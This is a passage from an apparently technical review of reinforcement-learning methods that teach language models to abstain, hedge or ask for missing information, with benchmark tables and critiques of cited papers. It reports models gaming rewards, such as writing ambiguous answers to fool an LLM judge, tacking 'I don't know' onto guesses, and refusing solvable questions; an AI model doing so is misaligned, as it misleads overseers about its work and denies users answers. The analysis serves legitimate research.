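Suppose a model attempts an answer in seven of eight rollouts, and each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct. About 52% of such groups will contain at least one correct answer, and in all of those the reward pushes the model away from "I don't know", although 90% of its answers are wrong. With random guessing on a four-option question, the share would rise to about 87%. *KARL*'s training questions were open-ended, where lucky guesses are rarer, but the rule still doesn't distinguish a model that can sometimes produce the correct answer from one that does so reliably.

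Whether a question counts as solvable also depends on how many rollouts attempt an answer. If only two of the eight do, the same model produces a correct answer in 19% of groups, so a question is less likely to count as solvable once the model has begun to abstain on it. Sampling fewer rollouts has a similar effect. With four per question instead of eight, correct answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2% and abstentions rose to about 57%. Sixteen rollouts did no better than eight.

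### What KARL costs

The researchers trained on NaturalQuestions alone and tested on it and on TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), GSM8K (school maths) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning). These are the results for Llama, as percentages of questions correct / abstained / wrong.

| Benchmark | Prompted | Binary reward | Ternary reward | KARL |
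|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |
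| GSM8K | 83.7 / 0.5 / 15.8 | 85.2 / 0 / 14.8 | 85.5 / 3.0 / 11.5 | 86.1 / 1.3 / 12.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.3 / 2.1 / 33.6 | 63.2 / 0 / 36.8 | 53.4 / 28.1 / 18.5 | 62.5 / 11.3 / 26.2 |

*KARL* reports that its method reduces false answers while maintaining or improving accuracy. On NaturalQuestions, its accuracy is 4.0 points higher than the prompted model's but 13.6 points lower than that of the answer-only baseline, which is trained with a binary reward. It also trails this baseline on the other three factual benchmarks, by 2.4 to 8.9 points. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap to the baseline ranges from 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge to 17.7 on BioASQ, where answer-only training raised accuracy from 43.2% to 60.7% and KARL left it at 43.0%.

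On the two reasoning benchmarks, Llama's accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline, and Qwen's fell by 1.0 and 3.7 points. This is reassuring about side effects, but Llama had little or no gain to lose on these benchmarks from answer-only training on factual questions.

KARL recovers some of the correct answers lost under the ternary reward. On NaturalQuestions, its share of correct answers is 7.8 points higher than the ternary reward's, and its share of wrong answers is 5.2 points higher. KARL therefore scores better unless a wrong answer counts more than 1.5 times as much as a correct one. If the two count equally, subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives 26.0 for KARL and 23.4 for the ternary reward. The ternary run was trained on exactly that score, so it must have ended below the highest reward it could have reached.

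When the first stage ran for the whole of training, the model answered 50.6% of questions correctly, abstained on 18.0% and got 31.4% wrong. The length of that stage therefore roughly controls how cautious the model is, though only the developer can adjust it.

### Using the share of correct attempts

Pan and colleagues use more of the information in a group of rollouts. Their method, Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting (TIAR), uses p̂, the share of rollouts that are correct. This doesn't measure agreement between rollouts, since eight identical wrong answers give p̂ = 0. Their preferred reward for abstaining is 1 − 2p̂, as explained in the previous section.

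Adding this reward to GRPO without other changes weakens the incentive to find correct answers on hard questions, where they are rare. For example, in a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, p̂ = 0.25 and the reward for abstaining rises from 0 to 0.5. This raises the group's mean and standard deviation, so the correct answer's advantage drops from about 1.89 to 1.26. In a trial of this version, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward.

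TIAR avoids this by computing ordinary ternary advantages first and then adding 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions. In the example, abstention's advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.88, while the correct answer's stays at 1.89. But when no attempt is correct, TIAR adds 1 to abstention's advantage, so it pushes the model harder towards abstaining in the groups that drive the trap. Pan and colleagues report no collapse, though they trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions.

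TIAR's gains over the ternary reward are small. Across AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the ternary reward. TIAR had a higher F1 on 17 of 31 datasets. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. Each result comes from a single training run, and adding only 0.3 of the adjustment did worse than adding none or all of it, which suggests that chance variation is at least as large as the effect. According to the abstract, TIAR had the best F1 in five of six categories, but on the six datasets reported in detail it was the sole leader on one with Llama and two with Qwen3 8B, and tied for first on one more with each. The experiments had no answer-only baseline, so they can't show how many correct answers are lost by using the method.

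### Scoring a stated confidence

The trap depends on abstaining being an action that replaces the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove that choice. Under their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model always answers and also states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

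$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term vanishes when q = p, so the model does best to state its true chance of being correct. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. At p = 0.4, stating a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.20.

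Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the supporting paragraphs. RLCR got 62.1% right, against 63.0% for a baseline rewarded only for correct answers. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the baseline. On maths, RLCR's accuracy was 72.7% against the baseline's 72.9%, and its calibration error was 0.10 against 0.26. RLCR lost far fewer correct answers than KARL did, but a fair comparison would also have to include the effect of an operator using the stated confidence to withhold answers.

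Good calibration is not enough for deciding which answers to withhold. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. A better measure is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69 on this measure, while the average probability that the answer-only model gave to the tokens of its answer scored 0.72. On maths, RLCR scored 0.67, and a separate classifier trained on the answer-only model's outputs scored 0.78. RLCR did better than both alternatives on six benchmarks outside the HotpotQA training data, with 0.68 against 0.60 for both token probability and the best classifier, though its calibration error there was still 0.21.

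The reward for correctness has to stay in the formula. With only the squared-error penalty, a model that is 40% likely to be right would lose 0.24 on average if it reported its confidence honestly, but could lose nothing by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that this exploit is possible but do not measure it. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score would bring the problem back even with the correctness reward, because logarithmic penalties have no upper limit.

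This reward also gives a model little incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong. An honest model with probability p of being correct expects to earn p². Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore adds less than 0.01 to its expected reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.09. A binary reward adds 0.05 in both cases. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* therefore recommends giving correctness more weight than calibration. When correctness had twice the weight, the paper's 1.5B model became more accurate and better calibrated on the same kind of mixture that had caused the collapse. The model's confidence was read from its internal activations, and the paper did not test confidence stated in words.

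### Refusing and hedging for reward

The best-documented way to exploit an abstention reward is to refuse questions that are difficult but solvable. The forced-answer test in the collapse experiments shows this directly, as do the abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues traced to time limits rather than to the puzzle. A falling error rate doesn't show whether the model could have solved the questions it declined, so an evaluator has to make the model answer them.

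*KARL* documents a second exploit. When a language model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstained, the policy learned to write ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as correct if it happened to contain the right answer and as an abstention if it did not, so the policy escaped the penalty for mistakes. The paper does not report how often this happened. In response, the researchers first searched for phrases such as "I don't know", classed any response that contained one as an abstention, and sent only the rest to the judge.

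That check also leaves room for responses that guess and abstain at once. In one response, the ternary model said that a chicken population would probably increase, but that it did not know the exact outcome. The grader counted this as an abstention, even though it gave the reader a prediction. A policy could learn to avoid penalties by adding "I don't know" to every doubtful guess, and users would still see the guesses. The example in *KARL* shows that the grader accepts such responses, but it does not show that training made them more common.

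Other exploits are possible. KARL's model answered one question with "a bibliographic or index database" and received full credit, so a policy might learn to list alternatives. Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge in training and evaluation, so a policy could improve its score by learning which phrases that judge classifies as abstention. KARL's reward also gives a model that abstains on everything +1 on every question, the same as a model that answers everything correctly. GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so it never reinforces a model for scoring higher than the starting model, but an algorithm that compared rewards across questions could learn to abstain on everything.

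## Training on problems with missing information

The abstention rewards in the last two sections assume that every question has an answer, which the model may or may not know. But some questions have no answer as stated. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* includes a problem that asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining ⊗. Nobody can answer this without the definition, whereas some people could answer a question about a stranger's birthday.

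"I don't know" is a fair reply about the birthday, because the user can look elsewhere. For the second question, it fails to tell the user that a definition is missing, which the user can probably supply. A better reply points out the missing definition or asks for it. For training, it also matters that whether a problem contains enough information does not depend on what the model knows. A trainer can therefore label problems in advance, and can make as many incomplete ones as needed by removing information from complete ones.

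### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, created unanswerable problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems. They instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to edit each problem by deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question itself. It could decline if no plausible edit existed. In one example from the instructions, a girl's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre race and double the amount for each further kilometre. The edited version omits the length of the race, so the total cannot be computed.

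The resulting dataset is called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, though their agreement was only moderate. Some of the problems in the remaining 13% are presumably still solvable, and the reward trains the model to give up on them.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer to a complete problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an edited one, and 0 for anything else. Every problem ends with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the incentive to abstain comes entirely from the edited problems. Suppose the model gives probability u to a problem being unanswerable and would solve it with probability p if it were complete. Abstaining then earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining pays when

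$$\frac{u}{1-u} > p$$

On an easy problem, with p close to 1, the model should abstain only if a gap is more likely than not. On a hard problem, with p = 0.1, it should abstain even if the chance of a gap is only 10%. This reward can therefore also teach a model to abstain on problems that are complete but difficult.

Song and colleagues first trained four models on complete problems only, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which estimates advantages with a second network instead of comparing rollouts within a group. They report that this training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80% in relative terms, though the models refused few unanswerable problems to begin with. In their example, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the problems in UMWP, a human-labelled set, before training and 8% after.

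They then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. Each cell below shows the percentage after answer-only training, then the percentage with the 10% mixture.

| Test set | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Refused: SUM test set | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
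| Refused: SelfAware | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| Correct: GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| Correct: MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| Correct: OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Correct: Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| Correct: AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Compared with an answer-only baseline, average accuracy over the five sets of solvable problems fell modestly, by between 2.0 and 3.6 points. The largest drops were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. Unlike the other models, the 1.5B model hardly learned to refuse from a 10% mixture. Like Granite on open-ended maths, it may have said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce that response.

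SelfAware includes factual questions with no available answer, such as where all aliens are located. Refusals of these questions also rose steeply, although the training data was all maths. Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The test is too weak to support that conclusion because it used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. These questions may also be easy to refuse. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 3B refused 82% of them without special training, but only 9% of the unanswerable questions in the paper's own broader test.

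### Five responses to an incomplete problem

Song and colleagues' reward is 0 for a clarifying question, the same as for an invented answer. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give these responses different rewards, using a method they call Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning (ACA-RL).

Its training problems also come from DeepScaleR. A language model splits each problem into background, conditions and question, then writes the solution as a graph whose arrows show which conditions and intermediate conclusions each conclusion depends on. The pipeline picks a condition that the answer depends on and damages it, for instance by deleting a number, loosening a relationship or narrowing a definition. This damage is likely to matter, whereas deleting a random sentence might remove only irrelevant detail. A model then rewrites the problem as fluent text, and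 a filter discards any problem that is still answerable. In a test against human labels, 94% of the problems the filter accepted were unanswerable. The pipeline produced 120,000 problems, each with a note of what is missing.

One of the originals describes a ten-problem contest in which a correct answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every problem and scores 29. If c is the number of correct answers, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. The edited version states only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, so seven is just one possibility. If a correct answer gained 4 points and a wrong one lost 7, Olivia would need nine correct answers to score 29.

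ACA-RL sorts responses to such a problem into five types. The rewards below are Tong and colleagues', and the sample responses are illustrations.

| Type | Response to the edited problem | Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | "How many points does a correct answer gain, and how many does a wrong one lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "If a correct answer gains a points and a wrong one loses b, she got (29 + 10b)/(a + b) right." | 0.6 | 75 |
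| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information to answer." | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost, she got 7 right." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Fabricates silently | "She got 7 right." | −1.0 | 0 |

A conditional answer contains most of the solution, and the user only has to fill in the missing numbers. But the reward as defined depends only on the type of response, so a formula with an algebra mistake gets the same 0.6 as a correct one. The ranking is also a matter of judgement, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a preference hierarchy. A user who forgot to mention a familiar scoring rule might find an answer based on a stated assumption more helpful than a refusal.

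Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) rank the responses differently in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They reward abstention on incomplete problems and instruct their training judge to count a formula with variables as a failure to abstain. The formula for Olivia's score would therefore earn no task reward under their method, compared with 0.6 under the other.

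Liang and colleagues give their model a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem, and another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that its explanation of what is missing matches a reference explanation. A vague refusal therefore gets a smaller reward than a useful one. ACA-RL achieves this only by distinguishing types.

### Results and costs

Tong and colleagues built the Missing-Premise Benchmark, a set of 274 incomplete problems verified by human experts. GPT-5 classifies each response, and the result is the average of the corresponding scores in the last column above. They compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, all starting from a version they had already fine-tuned on their synthetic data. Training on "I don't know" used the same incomplete problems as ACA-RL, but with Song and colleagues' reward. In the table, the first three result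 columns show average behaviour scores, and the rest show the percentage of complete problems solved.

| Training | Missing-Premise | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 33.53 | 20.51 | 83.69 | 75.20 | 37.08 | 47.0 |
| Answer-only baseline | 8.66 | 8.84 | 9.41 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 | 56.0 |
| "I don't know" | 48.72 | 45.74 | 42.95 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 | – |
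| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 51.50 | 46.91 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 | 53.7 |

Answer-only training made the model worse at handling incomplete problems. Its score of 8.66 means it silently invented the missing information in at least 65% of cases, since every other type of response scores 25 or more.

ACA-RL scored lower than that baseline by 2.35 points on GSM8K, 0.80 on MATH-500, 0.42 on AIME and 2.3 on SciBench, a set of university science problems. The AIME difference is one solved attempt out of 240. On LiveBench, a broader test, both models scored 59.0. The largest drop was on GSM8K's school word problems, perhaps because everyday problems leave many details unstated, so a model that checks for missing information has more to question. With Qwen3-14B, the drop on GSM8K was 4.24 points.

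ACA-RL's lead over "I don't know" training is harder to interpret. A model that abstained on everything would score exactly 50, so a model trained only to abstain could score little higher than its 48.72. Changing about 6% of responses from abstaining to asking would produce the 3-point lead. ACA-RL was also ahead on all three sets of incomplete problems with Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the direction of the effect is consistent. But of the two methods, only ACA-RL trained on the categories that the benchmark rewards. On a yes-or-no measure of abstention, "I don't know" training did better, scoring 95% on UMWP to ACA-RL's 91%.

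Human experts agreed with GPT-5's classifications on 95% to 98% of the responses they sampled. Those responses came from models that had not trained against this rubric, so the check shows little about whether a trained policy learns phrasing that GPT-5 classifies favourably.

The benchmark also ends once the model asks its question. Nobody replies with the number of points a correct answer gains, so the model's reward does not depend on whether that reply would have let it solve the problem. Testing this requires a conversation of several turns, which a later section covers.

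*Abstain-R1* shows a larger loss of performance on answerable questions. After training, Liang and colleagues' 3B model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions and correctly identified what was missing in 55.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% before training to 57.2%, but a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that their method preserves performance on answerable questions. The full method wrongly refused 20.4% of these, compared with 0.5% for the version trained without unanswerable questions, even though the full method deducts a point for each wrong refusal. Without the deduction, wrong refusals rose to 36.2%.

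When Liang and colleagues skipped the supervised stage that precedes reinforcement learning, the model still refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but identified the missing information in only 8.5%. Reinforcement learning alone could teach the model to refuse, but identifying what was missing, which is the useful part, depended heavily on worked examples.

Gu and colleagues address the failure described in the first section, where a model notices a gap and answers anyway. Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether the problem is answerable before it starts solving, and stop there if the verdict is no. Training also rewards responses that keep to this format and act on the verdict. With a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, abstention on incomplete problems rose from 18.6% to 88.5%, compared with 52.7% for reinforcement learning on the same kind of data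 without the verdict. These averages include questions on history, science and medicine, although the training data was mainly maths. Accuracy on complete problems fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Gu and colleagues did not train a comparison model only to answer, so the full loss of accuracy could be larger.

### The share of incomplete problems

The inequality for Song and colleagues' reward suggests why the mixture matters. If a model cannot tell complete problems from incomplete ones, its best estimate of u is the share of incomplete problems in the training data. When that share is 10%, abstaining has the higher expected reward only on problems the model would solve less than about 11% of the time. At 30% the threshold rises to 43%, and at 50% the model can abstain on everything without lowering its expected reward. Real models can tell some of the problems apart, so the effect should be weaker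 in practice but in the same direction.

Tong and colleagues compared three mixtures in short runs of 100 steps on 10,000 problems.

| Incomplete problems | Missing-Premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

Going from 10% to 30% raised the score on incomplete problems by 15.5 points and lowered the score on each set of complete problems by about 2.4. Going from 30% to 50% raised the score on incomplete problems by another 9.4 points but lowered the score on each complete set by about 8. Tong and colleagues chose 30%.

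Song and colleagues found that making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had almost no effect, while 10% was enough for three of their four models. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, but barely changed for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The 10% mixture did not work for their 1.5B model, but at 30% that model refused about 90% of unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy. No single ratio therefore suits every model. ACA-RL may need a larger share because asking for missing information and giving conditional answers are harder to learn than a fixed refusal phrase. In its training runs, abstentions appeared early, and the other two responses only gradually replaced some of them.

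### Recognizing the gap or the edit

If edited problems look different from the rest, a model could earn these rewards without checking whether a problem is complete. In ACA-RL's training data, a language model rewrote every incomplete problem, while the complete ones came unchanged from the original collection. A model trained on this data could learn to ask a question whenever it recognizes the rewriting style. SUM's edits are often lighter, but some leave odd wording. For example, one clock problem now ends with "What is the previous angle?"

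Accuracy on GSM8K or AIME would not expose this shortcut, because those problems are unedited too. A direct test would have the same language model rewrite complete problems without removing anything, and count how often the trained model still asks or abstains. Neither Song and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues report this test. Reading comprehension researchers have long used a similar control, giving a model the question without the passage. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), models tested this way easily identified some unanswerable questions from their wording, such as a reference to "the following" with nothing after it.

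Tests on problems that other people made in other ways give mixed results. Models trained on SUM refused most of UMWP's human-labelled problems, so they had learned more than the style of o3-mini. However, Song and colleagues modelled their five kinds of edit on UMWP's categories. Tong and colleagues also trained a model on the same amount of data from Treecut, which makes word problems unanswerable by removing a link from a chain of dependencies. That model scored only 15.41 on their benchmark, compared with 47.35 after training on SUM and 51.73 after training on their own data. Training on one kind of missing information evidently does not always help with another. SUM may have transferred better because it and Tong and colleagues' dataset alter DeepScaleR problems in similar ways.

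Outside maths, *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports that a model trained with rewards named specific flaws in badly supported claims and wrongly refused only 3 of 281 sound ones. All but five of the sound claims came from the same distribution as the training data, so here too the model may have relied on learned cues.

The invitation to say "I don't know" may itself prompt models to abstain. When Tong and colleagues added it to the prompt, even their answer-only model abstained on 74% of UMWP, slightly more than before reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues' answer-only models almost never abstained, possibly because the invitation was attached to their training problems and the answer-only runs never rewarded accepting it. The size of the hallucination tax may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the reward. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition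 via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) removes the invitation when it trains a comparison model on SUM, so that abstention cannot depend on it.

Deleting information also produces only one kind of faulty problem, so it gives a model practice at noticing missing facts but little at doubting unsupported ones. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) took school maths problems that lacked a needed fact and added an unsupported statement to the question. When the statement was useless, such as where a seller was born, Qwen 2.5 7B identified 89% of the problems as unanswerable. When the statement supplied a usable but invented price, the rate fell to 74%, and the other three models tested showed the same pattern. Madiraju notes that accepting a price a user states is often reasonable, but doing so is riskier when the figure comes from a retrieved document or another program.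 None of these models had trained on incomplete problems in the ways described here.

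## Rubrics as rewards

A reward that depends only on the type of response, as ACA-RL's does, ignores how good the content is. Advice to someone with chest pain can be good in some respects and bad in others, and there is no answer key for grading it overall. A rubric breaks that judgment into a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and requires that a judge can check each criterion independently of the others.

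### From a checklist to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first correction is only partial, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting one of the blood values. It deducts 1 point for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

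An LLM judge answers yes or no to each criterion. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when response y meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(y) = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The denominator counts only positive weights, so a response that does everything the rubric rewards and makes none of the mistakes it penalizes scores 1. Clipping raises negative totals to 0. Suppose a response applies the formula, shows its working with the patient's data, then recommends all 780 at once without mentioning the risk. It earns 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10 of 22 points, a reward of 0.45.

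Gunjal and colleagues point out that verifiable-reward training uses a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer matches the key", which has weight 1. Without the clipping, the ternary reward is also a rubric, with a second criterion that penalizes wrong answers.

GRPO then computes advantages, which depend only on the relative differences between rewards in a group. Deducting points for a mistake therefore has the same effect as awarding those points for avoiding it, and scaling mainly makes scores comparable across prompts. Clipping does change the advantages, because responses with −2 and −12 points both get a reward of 0. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain sum of points, without scaling or clipping.

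Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. This avoids setting numerical weights by hand, but makes it harder to see why a response got its score.

### Gains over simpler judge scores

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, which together averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. Both models had a reference answer to work from. For explicit aggregation, the researchers replaced the individual points with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. GPT-4o mini judged 16 responses to each prompt.

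They tested the medical model on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7%. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

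A further experiment examined where the gains come from, using separate parts of HealthBench for training and testing. Training with plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%, and ratings against a reference answer gave 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with one gave 35.9%. A rubric alone therefore helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and combining them helped most.

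The size of the advantage is uncertain. GPT-4o mini judged both the training and the test responses in the main comparison, which favours methods that suit that judge. When the researchers tried four different training judges, rubrics' lead over plain ratings ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points. The experiments also lack an answer-only baseline, so they can't show whether rubric training yields more correct answers on GPQA-Diamond than verifiable rewards would.

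### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and repeating that for every field would be expensive. Gunjal and colleagues found little advantage in training with physicians' rubrics, which gave a score of 34.8%, about a point lower than rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers. However, *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a benchmark showing a persistent gap in quality between expert and generated rubrics, and tries to narrow it using agreement between several models.

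Generated rubrics tend to be generic unless the model has good examples. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write criteria for medical dialogues, using similar HealthBench cases and their physician-written rubrics as retrieved examples. Training on these rubrics gave a score of 17.9 on HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's 1,000 hardest conversations, compared with 10.7 for rubrics written without retrieval. Without the examples, DeepSeek-R1 repeated stock criteria, such as asking how long symptoms have lasted, across many unrelated cases. *CLR-voyance* (2026) also supplies examples and updates them with clinicians' edits.

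Developers can also revise an existing rubric. Before training, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another revise the rubric until that response loses points.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes which criteria count during training. It sorts HealthBench's criteria into five classes, including completeness and context awareness, and rewards one class at a time. Across four sizes of Qwen3, models trained this way scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher out of 100 than models trained on the usual weighted sum. Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding averaging, which shrinks the differences between responses. The variance of the reward was 0.10 for the full sum and 0.20 for context awareness alone. But GRPO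 divides by the standard deviation, which largely undoes a uniform shrinkage. Their other argument, that easy criteria can mask failures on hard ones in a sum, is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues describe other methods in which the rubric itself develops from the model's behaviour during training.

### Seeking context and handling uncertainty

A rubric can reward deference only if some of its criteria describe deference. HealthBench has such criteria. It assigns each conversation to one of seven themes, including context seeking and responding under uncertainty (labelled "hedging" in the results below), and each criterion to one of five behavioural axes. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the accuracy axis includes signalling uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, and the context awareness axis includes asking clarifying questions when necessary.

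In one conversation about uncertainty, a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducts 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. It awards 8 for explaining that tea is not enough on its own, 7 for discussing the trial evidence without overstating it, and 6 for recommending that the user consult a health professional first. On these four of the rubric's 15 criteria, Qwen3-4B scored −10 before rubric training and +21 after.

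That comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who report HealthBench-Hard results by theme and axis after training on 2,000, 8,000 and 28,000 dialogues. GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

| HealthBench-Hard score | Before training | 2,000 | 8,000 | 28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme: context seeking | 8.5 | 37.8 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| Theme: hedging | 12.2 | 32.2 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Axis: context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
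| Axis: accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Axis: completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 42.0 | 48.9 |
| Axis: communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| Axis: instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| Total | 7.0 | 27.5 | 33.6 | 37.3 |

The gains in both deference themes are large, but a theme score covers all the criteria in that theme's conversations, including ones about medical content. A context-seeking score of 50.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model asked a question in half of the conversations. The context awareness axis measures context-seeking more directly, though it also includes adapting to the user's role and region.

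Longer answers probably account for part of the improvement, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. Completeness rose more than any other score, and in a run on 2,000 dialogues without filtering, the average response grew from about 560 tokens early in training to 2,288 at the end. Communication quality fell by 15 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the emphasis on negative criteria, which encouraged longer and more defensive responses.

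Some of the gain may also not have required reinforcement learning. On 200 test cases, the model trained on 2,000 dialogues gained 11.1 points, while a version that only imitated answers from a stronger medical model gained 6.3. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of −1.2 to +10.5 points. Neither comparison is an answer-only baseline. The training rubrics were modelled on other HealthBench rubrics, so the results show that the behaviour carries over to new conversations, but don't show whether it carries over to a different style of grading.

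### Scoring a question

Suppose a parent writes, "My daughter has a fever. How much paracetamol should I give her?" The dose depends on her age or weight, and the parent has given neither. The rubric below is an illustration, and so are three responses to it:

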